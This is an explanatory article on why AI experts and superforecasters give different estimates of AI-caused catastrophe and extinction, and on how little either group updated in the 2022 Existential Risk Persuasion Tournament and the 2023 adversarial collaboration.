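# How AI experts respond when skilled generalist forecasters give lower estimates of AI risk

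## Who are the generalist forecasters and the AI experts, and how far apart are they?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) and its dangers tend to give higher estimates than skilled generalist forecasters of the chance that AI will one day kill a large part of humanity. The best-documented case is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for which the Forecasting Research Institute, an organization that studies methods of prediction, recruited 169 people from both groups. From June to October, they forecast threats to humanity, including AI, and tried to change one another's minds.

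The forecasters have a measured record of accuracy, though on other subjects, while the experts have first-hand knowledge of the technology or the arguments about its risks. An expert who learns that skilled forecasters give a much lower figure has to decide whether to lower their own estimate, and by how much, decades before anyone can check who was right.

### How superforecasters earn the name

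A superforecaster is someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term dates from a competition that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a funding agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Thousands of volunteers gave the team probability estimates on questions about world affairs. The team scored the estimates once the outcomes were known, and after each year put roughly the top 2% of volunteers into separate groups. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, selecting these people made the forecasts more accurate than a simple average of the crowd, as did training, teamwork and weighting.

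The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a government falling before June. If it falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it survives, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (The original version also adds the squared error on "no", which doubles all these figures.)

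The Brier score rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and willingness to give probabilities further from 50%. It is much less useful for distinguishing between small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% will on average score only about 0.0007 worse per question than one who says 3%. The difference between saying 80% and 70% about something that then happens is 0.05, about seventy times as large. An excellent Brier record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a person can distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.4% one.

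The superforecasters' track record is also limited in range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its post on the tournament's results, credits them with accuracy over short time horizons, which a reply to the post gives as zero to two years. Most of the questions behind that record concerned geopolitics and economics. Rose Hadshar, in a summary of the AI results that she wrote with the institute, notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical fields like AI, to long-range forecasts, or to events unlike anything in the past. But she suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's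 nearer-term questions.

### Who counts as an AI expert

To identify experts for the XPT, two analysts independently assessed applicants by publication record and work history rather than forecasting scores, and a third settled disagreements. About 30 people answered the main AI questions as AI experts. They were volunteers, and the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that they did not represent their fields. The institute reports that 42% of the tournament's experts of all kinds said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard AI as one of the gravest dangers of the century.

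AI Impacts, a research group that surveys the field, chooses its experts quite differently. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Most such researchers work on making systems perform better, and few study catastrophic risk for a living. Grace, Stewart and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape the outcome.

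AI safety researchers, who work on keeping advanced systems under human control, often give much higher figures. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, according to the Czech outlet SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026). Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. Small surveys of people who work on existential risk have found medians of 25% to 30%, though they defined the outcome in different ways. Such people chose the work partly because the risk worried them, so their answers cannot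 represent the whole field. AI experts also include Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, who has put the danger of extinction from AI below that of an asteroid strike.

Profession seems to affect people's forecasts less than involvement with AI safety does. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals in what they expected of AI. Superforecasters and experts also differed on few questions, and where they did, the experts tended to expect more AI progress.

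### The gap in 2022

The tournament asked about two outcomes, and each has a precise definition. A *catastrophe* meant that AI caused the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Extinction* meant that AI either wiped out humanity or brought the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
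| AI-caused catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI-caused extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The median expert's estimate for catastrophe by 2100 was between five and six times the median superforecaster's, and for extinction it was about eight times. The ratios were far larger for nearer dates. The expert median for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecaster median, although both were so small that the two groups in effect agreed it would not happen.

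The forecasters' doubts that powerful AI would arrive in time explain part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or a transformation of similar depth. On that assumption, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median was still six times higher, so most of the disagreement must concern what happens once such systems exist.

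The groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. But when the budget was a hypothetical $50 billion, in a world with no existing spending on these risks, superforecasters ultimately put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters regarded AI as underfunded at the margin, even given their own low estimates of the risk.

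### Where the pattern fails

Estimates varied widely around each group's median. The superforecasters' highest estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. A randomly chosen superforecaster could easily be more worried than a randomly chosen expert.

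Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the tournament also scored people on how well they predicted others' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The five AI experts who did best at this had a median forecast of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, closer to the superforecasters' 2.13% than to the AI experts' overall median of 12%, though a result from only five people is weak evidence.

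Skilled generalists do not all give low figures either. In Hadshar's comparison, Metaculus, a public platform that pools its users' predictions, gave a 3.99% chance of an AI failure cutting the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction. Both figures are above the superforecaster medians and below the expert ones. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one reader noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out a handful of forecasters for especially strong results in his annual contest. They included Metaculus, the forecasting team Samotsvety and, more tentatively, Peter Wildeford. According to the reader, all three give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny and that the three might have similar views because they belong to the same community. Even so, the pattern is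 some evidence against the view that forecasting skill by itself leads to low estimates.

On some questions, superforecasters give higher estimates than experts. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, but they disagree with the experts about whether that harm will grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

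The panel's experts still give higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than its superforecasters do. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026 gives medians of 5% among experts and 2.4% among superforecasters for a catastrophe by 2100, and 0.3% and 0.1% for one by 2030. The experts' median for 2100 is about twice the superforecasters', compared with between five and six times in 2022. However, LEAP and the XPT drew on different experts, so the narrower gap does not mean that any individual changed their estimate. The experts' figure also depends heavily on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

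Machine-learning researchers also disagree among themselves. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to SMARTmania, 1,489 respondents gave a median chance of 10% for human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. A minority gave much higher figures, which pulled the mean up to 18%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part.

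The 2023 round is older but shows more fully how widely answers varied. One version of the question asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. Grace and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked whether some kinds of researcher had been more likely to reply and found similar response rates in most groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but such a check can only compare traits that are known for people who didn't reply, and their level of worry about AI is seldom known.

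None of these survey figures belongs beside the tournament's extinction medians. Disempowerment can happen with everyone alive, and the 2023 question set no deadline.

### How the wording of a question moves small probabilities

The XPT's organizers also surveyed members of the public, 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute first gave examples of very unlikely events and then asked for odds in the form "1 in so many". The median fell by about six orders of magnitude, which from 5% would be about one in 20 million.

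The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about this, and some proposed experiments to separate the two effects. A more pressing question is whether superforecasters and experts would respond as the public did, since the comparison covered only the public. One Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller in the tournament because most experts arrived with settled views and superforecasters are comfortable with both formats. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could cut the estimates a thousandfold.

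Some evidence supports the critic's view of the experts. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' forecasts depended on the wording of the question, despite their specialist knowledge. They randomly gave researchers one of two forms of a question about when machines will outperform humans at every task. Researchers who named a year for each of several fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. The XPT's background material on AI may also have influenced estimates, since it listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%, and people asked for an unfamiliar number tend to stay near one they have just read.

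All the tournament's participants answered in the same format. If the format affected everyone equally, it would shift both medians without changing the ratio between them, so it could explain the gap only if it affected one group more strongly. The absolute numbers are less reliable. A median of 0.0001% is best read as "practically no chance", and the exact number of zeros means little.

### Measuring a gap, and a change of mind

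Percentage points are a poor way to measure differences between probabilities this small. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a change of less than one point, yet it takes as much evidence to justify as going from 50% to 91%. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), and both changes multiply the odds by about ten. Log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), turn that multiplication into addition, so equal distances on the log-odds scale represent equal amounts of evidence.

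Whether the experts and superforecasters of 2022 disagreed more about catastrophe or extinction depends on the scale. In percentage points, they were further apart on catastrophe by 2100 (9.9 points) than on extinction (2.6 points). In base-10 log odds, they were further apart on extinction (0.91) than on catastrophe (0.80).

To describe how far a person moves after hearing someone else's estimate, psychologists use the *weight of advice*:

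weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an expert puts a risk at 10%, hears that a skilled forecaster puts it at 2%, and moves to 8%. The expert has moved two of the eight percentage points between the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that the expert didn't move, and a weight of 1 would mean that the expert adopted the forecaster's figure. A negative weight would mean that the expert moved away from that figure.

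In log odds, the same move has a weight of only 0.14, because going from 8% to 2% takes much more evidence than going from 10% to 8%. To move a quarter of the way on that scale, the expert would have to drop to about 6.8%. A study that reports movement in percentage points can therefore make experts look more responsive than one that reports the same answers in log odds.

Weight of advice also does not capture why an expert changed their estimate. An expert who moves from 10% to 8% may have the same weight of advice, 0.25, whether they found the forecaster's argument good or deferred to the forecaster's good record.

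## Did experts lower their estimates during the 2022 tournament?

The experts hardly lowered their estimates of AI risk, although the organizers had designed the tournament around persuasion. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described teams that would write explanations good enough to change other people's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The experts did move toward the generalists' view on a narrower question, the cost of the largest AI training run (the computation that produces a model), but this made their estimates less accurate.

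### Who took part and what they could see

The tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the organizers' pages, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swap these numbers. Hadshar's summary of the AI results has the same mistake in its text, but its table lists answers from 88 superforecasters on the main AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

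Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate change, and 15 in long-run threats to humanity in general. The expert medians for AI catastrophe and extinction come from the AI specialists alone, but most of the experts who could join a discussion of AI specialized in other fields.

Everyone went through the same four stages:

| Stage | Who worked together | What an expert could see |
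|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody; each person forecast alone | No other participant's forecast |
| 2 | Teams of experts only, or of superforecasters only | The forecasts and reasons of fellow experts |
| 3 | Mixed teams | The forecasts and reasons of superforecasters on the same team |
| 4 | Teams exchanging their work | The forecasts and reasons of other teams as well |

Team members argued in writing, and each team wrote a "rationale" setting out its members' main arguments. After the first stage, participants could often tell whose forecast they were reading.

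Experts heard nothing from the superforecasters until the third stage. One participant later recalled that by then people had been taking part for months, and that comments, which were required in the first team stage, had become optional. The organizers thus pressed hardest for discussion while experts were talking only to other experts. Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

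The tournament also spread people's attention over 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said the organizers assigned each person at least 15 questions to concentrate on and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey's account on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

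McCluskey remembered clearly succeeding in persuading one participant, who thought it a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the participant then accepted that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that he had similar doubts that they never discussed. Resolving one doubt at a time changes a final estimate slowly. Suppose a forecaster reaches 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely steps. An argument that doubles the probability of one step raises the total only to 0.8%. If an expert at 3% halves the probability of one step, the expert's estimate falls to 1.5%, which is still almost twice the forecaster's.

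### How little the estimates of AI risk moved

In *Forecasting existential risks*, the tournament's full report, Karger et al. (2023) describe large disagreements and "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the widest disagreement on AI. They write that the most pressing practical question is why the superforecasters were unmoved by the experts' much higher estimates, and why the experts were "so unmoved by the superforecasters' lower estimates". They also find it hard to explain scientifically why rational people rewarded for persuading one another did not converge after exchanging millions of words.

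The final median estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 were 3% among experts and 0.38% among generalist forecasters. If two people held those estimates and each gave the other's opinion as much weight as their own, measured in log odds, both would end near 1%. The group medians showed no comparable convergence. This does not mean that every expert kept the same estimate, because a median can stay the same if about as many people raise their estimates as lower them.

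The superforecasters' priorities moved slightly away from the experts'. In the survey before the tournament, they gave AI the largest share of the hypothetical $50 billion. In the survey after it, Hadshar reports, they gave the largest share to nuclear risk. The change might just reflect who was left to answer the second survey.

The groups also stayed apart on nuclear war, so whatever kept them apart on AI probably isn't specific to AI. The nuclear specialists' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was nearly eight. The AI gap was much larger in percentage points (2.6 against about 0.5), but the two gaps were almost the same size in log odds.

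Biological risk is a poorer comparison because the organizers left catastrophic and extinction risks from engineered pathogens out of the main tournament. Funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous information. The organizers asked about these risks only once, in a survey afterwards, so participants had no chance to persuade each other. On a major pandemic of natural origin, for which there are centuries of data, experts estimated an 8% chance by 2100 and superforecasters 4%. Astral Codex Ten treats both estimates as reasonable readings of history and argues that the groups agreed where past data could guide them and disagreed about unprecedented events. The twofold difference on natural pandemics is much smaller than the gaps on extinction.

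In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. Most did not, according to Astral Codex Ten. The estimate of AI catastrophe on Metaculus, however, rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, according to the same post. Some of that rise could come from forecasters who joined Metaculus during that time.

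### The cost of the largest training run

In Question 46, tournament participants forecast how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased systems counted, and if no authoritative source existed, a panel of experts would settle the answer.

The experts' spending estimates started well above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion. The superforecasters' estimates rose, but by less. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar reports final medians for 2024 of $60 million among experts and $35 million among superforecasters. Both groups expected slow growth after that. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050.

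Much of the disagreement came from differences in method. People with low forecasts multiplied the current cost of a large run by a modest factor. People with high forecasts looked at what companies could afford, or what governments had once paid for projects such as the atomic bomb, and assumed spending would rise quickly toward those levels.

The team rationales that Hadshar quotes give several reasons for a low figure. Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for some years. One team pointed out that the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion if the fast growth of the 2010s had continued, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The same team cited an AI Impacts analysis which found that, at the old growth rate, training costs would exceed the total budgets of the largest companies by 2023 or 2024. Other reasons were that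 Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that cheaper chips and better algorithms might offset the growth in model size. Some forecasters thought that the recent spending had been researchers showing off, and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

Teams also used technical findings, such as those from Chinchilla, a model DeepMind trained in 2022. Its results suggested that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text used to train them. One team concluded that suitable text was running short and that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. But the finding was about how to divide a given amount of computing between model size and training text, and did not by itself imply that anyone would buy less computing.

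Other participants argued for higher figures, saying that several wealthy companies were competing, that AI would earn more money as it improved, and that a government might start a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Some followed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she had modeled when developers could afford enough computing for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly, and she assumed a training run costing $1 billion by 2025.

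OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament closed. A leak put its training cost at $63 million, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Epoch, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimated about $60 million. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was therefore already too low with well over a year to go, and any further growth in training costs would make the experts' median too low as well.

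Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* shows how much costs then rose. The platform has resolved the question for one year at $178 million, five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. For the three later years, its users' median forecasts were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion or more. Outsiders have to estimate such costs, and estimates vary with what they include, but every estimate here is above $35 million. Some of those who argued for low figures had expected less than $110 million even in 2030.

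Part of the reason is that the tournament's participants were guessing about the present as well as the future. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that when forecasting stopped in October 2022, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it was spending on GPT-4. Given the release date, OpenAI had probably spent much of the money by then. Cotra had warned that the most expensive training run at any time would probably not be public yet, and might cost two to eight times as much as the largest published one. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* observes that the participants did not mention this possibility, even though the rules counted unreleased systems.

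They also misjudged the trend. Spending had fallen behind the extreme growth of the 2010s, when the computing used in the largest runs doubled every three or four months. But newer data suggested a doubling time of about six months, which is still very fast. A trend can't go on forever, but we can't tell from that alone when it will end. Epoch's estimate of growth in spending, 34% to 91% a year, is entirely above the ranges implied by the superforecasters' answers (6% to 11%) and the experts' (6% to 20%).

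### What the case shows about the cost of deferring

Moving toward another person's estimate helps if the truth lies in that direction and hurts if it lies in the other. With $178 million as the answer, an expert who estimated $60 million was too low by a factor of three. Moving halfway to the superforecasters' figure would have increased the error to a factor of four, and adopting their figure would have increased it to a factor of five. An expert who defers to superforecasters on AI catastrophe takes the same risk, and won't know for decades whether deferring helped.

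The example shows that deferring can do harm, but not how often, because readers of the results picked it out for how badly it went. The rest of the evidence on combining opinions is more favorable. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the nearer-term questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that the median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. On most questions, then, a participant would have become more accurate by moving toward the group.

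The experts who lowered their spending forecasts were also probably not the ones with the most relevant expertise. Only five or six AI specialists answered the questions on computing costs and efficiency, too few to analyze separately, so Hadshar reports figures for 14 to 21 experts of all kinds. About a third of them worked in fields other than AI or general existential risk. If a nuclear weapons specialist lowers a forecast about computing budgets after talking to a superforecaster, neither of them specializes in the subject.

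The concession also didn't have to change anyone's view of AI risk, although on some models it should have. Epoch's Direct Approach model estimates when transformative AI will arrive, defined here as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. With Epoch's inputs, the median date was 2036. When Hadshar substituted the experts' forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress, it became 2052, and with the superforecasters' forecasts it became 2065. Growth in spending made the largest difference. An expert who had based a timeline on such a model and then mistakenly deferred on spending would have pushed the date back by years.

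The participants evidently did not derive their overall views from their forecasts of the model's inputs. With those inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts said 16%. A person can therefore change a forecast on spending without changing their overall view.

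### A number, an argument or the passing of time

An expert's forecast could have fallen during the tournament for at least three reasons. The expert may have deferred to the superforecasters by adjusting toward their lower number after seeing it. The expert may also have found one of their arguments convincing or responded to something that happened in the world between June and October, neither of which is deference.

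The tournament's results can't separate the effects of seeing the superforecasters' numbers, reading their arguments, and forecasting again after some time, because numbers and arguments arrived together and everyone went through the stages in the same order. Separating these effects would require an organizer to assign experts at random to three groups. One group would see only the superforecasters' numbers, another would see only their arguments, with names and numbers removed, and the third would see neither and forecast again after four months.

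That third group would have been especially valuable for the spending question. In August 2022, midway through the tournament, Cotra updated her own model and said she now thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely. Her reason was a market downturn that had hit technology companies hard, not the tournament's superforecasters. If the same news reached the experts, they would have lowered their estimates somewhat even without the superforecasters.

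The opposite finding, that experts didn't move on AI risk, has the same weakness. It could mean that experts saw the superforecasters' numbers and gave them no weight, or that they barely noticed them. Hadshar reports that experts were worse than superforecasters at predicting superforecasters' answers, though the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Some experts may therefore have ended the tournament without a clear idea of the superforecasters' estimate.

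### The evaluators' criticisms and the 2025 version

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the 2023 report, *Evaluation 1* on July 29, 2024 and *Evaluation 2* on August 1. It later asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the version of the report that appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. The result, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, so its judgments deserve less trust than the passages it quotes.

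One of the listed criticisms concerns dropouts. According to a footnote in the 2025 article, quoted in *Deep Analysis*, 111 people completed all four stages: 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. About half of the experts had left, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Dropouts can change a median even when nobody changes their mind. If five experts put a risk at 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 50%, their median is 10%, but it falls to 3% if the two most worried leave. If the least worried experts left instead, that could hide a real fall in the estimates of those who stayed. Some analyses in the 2025 article include data from people who dropped out, but the article appears to contain no formal test for this bias and to discuss the problem less than the 2023 report did.

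The reviewers also criticized the statistics. Both versions give a bootstrapped confidence interval for each median, which is calculated by repeatedly drawing new samples from the answers and recording how much the median varies between them. The interval describes how precisely the tournament measured the group's median, so it can be narrow even when individual forecasters are very unsure. The reviewers also objected that the report had not estimated dependence. Dependence between forecasters matters a great deal here because people who have spent weeks on the same team have read the same arguments and no longer provide independent opinions. The answers of 88 superforecasters therefore carry less information than those of 88 strangers would. The journal version kept the same methods.

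The article does contain a new discussion of anonymity. In the Delphi method, which researchers have long used to gather expert opinion, participants give estimates anonymously, read a controlled summary of the group's answers, and then revise. The tournament borrowed from this method but let participants see one another's forecasts earlier than many Delphi studies do, and did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage. In a passage that *Deep Analysis* quotes, the article says this choice "may have been a mistake". People change their minds more easily when they have not committed themselves in public and can revise an estimate in private. An expert who had defended 10% in front of colleagues in the second stage would have had to back down in front of the same colleagues to lower that estimate in the third.

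As an answer to the puzzle of 2023, the journal version also proposes that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The reviewers probably didn't prompt many of these changes, because the journal had its own reviewers and accepted the article only about three months after the reviews appeared. The article suggests anonymous forecasts in all four stages of a future tournament.

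## Did longer and closer argument change experts' minds?

Eleven experts who spent two months in 2023 arguing with skeptics about AI ended, as a group, with slightly lower estimates of the risk. Six lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had set up the study partly to answer critics of its 2022 tournament. Some critics thought the participants had spent too little time on AI to absorb the arguments, and others thought the tournament had lacked experts who could make the case for concern.

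The institute chose an *adversarial collaboration*, a study that opponents carry out together. Each side has to state the other's case fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In 2024 the institute published the full account, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, with a subtitle that mentions the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. Their peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, with a subtitle that mentions the method's "limits" instead.

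### Eight weeks of paired argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their written reasoning had impressed the organizers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute wanted 11 people likely to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

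This recruitment limits what we can learn about experts from the study. The concerned participants came largely through the funder's contacts and the effective altruism movement, so they are more representative of one school of thought than of AI researchers. The institute also looked for people who would communicate well and cooperate, and such people may be easier to persuade than their colleagues. The groups also didn't divide neatly by profession, since two of the skeptics were domain experts and several concerned participants had strong public records of short-range forecasting.

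The central question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse without recovery, in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This definition differs from the 2022 tournament's definitions of both catastrophe and extinction, so the 2023 figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

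The work ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on points of disagreement and occasionally stepped in when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls.

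The organizers gave the skeptics extra preparation, asking them to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could transform the world soon, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The study was therefore a better test of whether learning the other side's case changes forecasters' minds than of whether it changes experts' minds. The median expert spent less than four hours a week on the project.

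### How far the estimates moved

Rosenberg and colleagues report these forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to go up or down, all six would have gone down only 1 time in 64, so chance is a poor explanation. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another went up only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so whether they moved toward the experts depends on which average one uses.

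The study took place soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, when regulators and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six experts who lowered their forecasts cited the policy response. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown in research now seemed more likely. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three account for 38 of the roughly 51 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell in total.

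Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which reclassifies the danger more than it reduces it. The third gave no reason.

The effects of the news and the discussion are hard to separate. The expert who went from 21% to 18% reported thinking more deeply about regulation, which the original forecast had largely left out. The skeptics had been arguing that society would respond to the danger, and their argument may have prompted this thinking, though the expert did not credit them.

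The medians give a rough weight of advice, meaning the fraction of the gap between the groups that each group closed. The concerned experts' median moved 5 percentage points toward a skeptical median 24.9 points away, a weight of 0.20 in probability but only 0.05 in log odds. The skeptics' weight was 0.0008 in probability and 0.03 in log odds. The experts therefore appear about 250 times as responsive as the skeptics in probability, but in log odds both groups barely moved.

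Even these small weights probably overstate how much the skeptics persuaded the experts. They include the effects of two months of news as well as the discussion, and the calculation treats each group's median as one person's forecast. The study also had no comparison group of experts who forecast again after eight weeks but had no discussion with the skeptics. Without that comparison, 0.20 and 0.05 are closer to high estimates of persuasion's effect than to measurements of it.

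Small shifts in belief are common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. Some had run new studies with their opponents and learned when each side's intuition held, whereas the participants in the AI study had only arguments, forecasts and the news to go on. They could not check forecasts for 2100 against outcomes during the eight-week study.

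### Whether the groups understood each other

Many readers of the 2022 results suspected that the groups had never really engaged with each other. If so, two months of paired calls should have brought their views closer. Rosenberg and colleagues also checked understanding directly by asking everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also thought that people would probably learn to control AI. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when they summarized the skeptics' case. Both groups also gave similar accounts of the case for concern, which was that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make a powerful system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend (the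 *alignment* problem), and that competition pushed companies to be careless.

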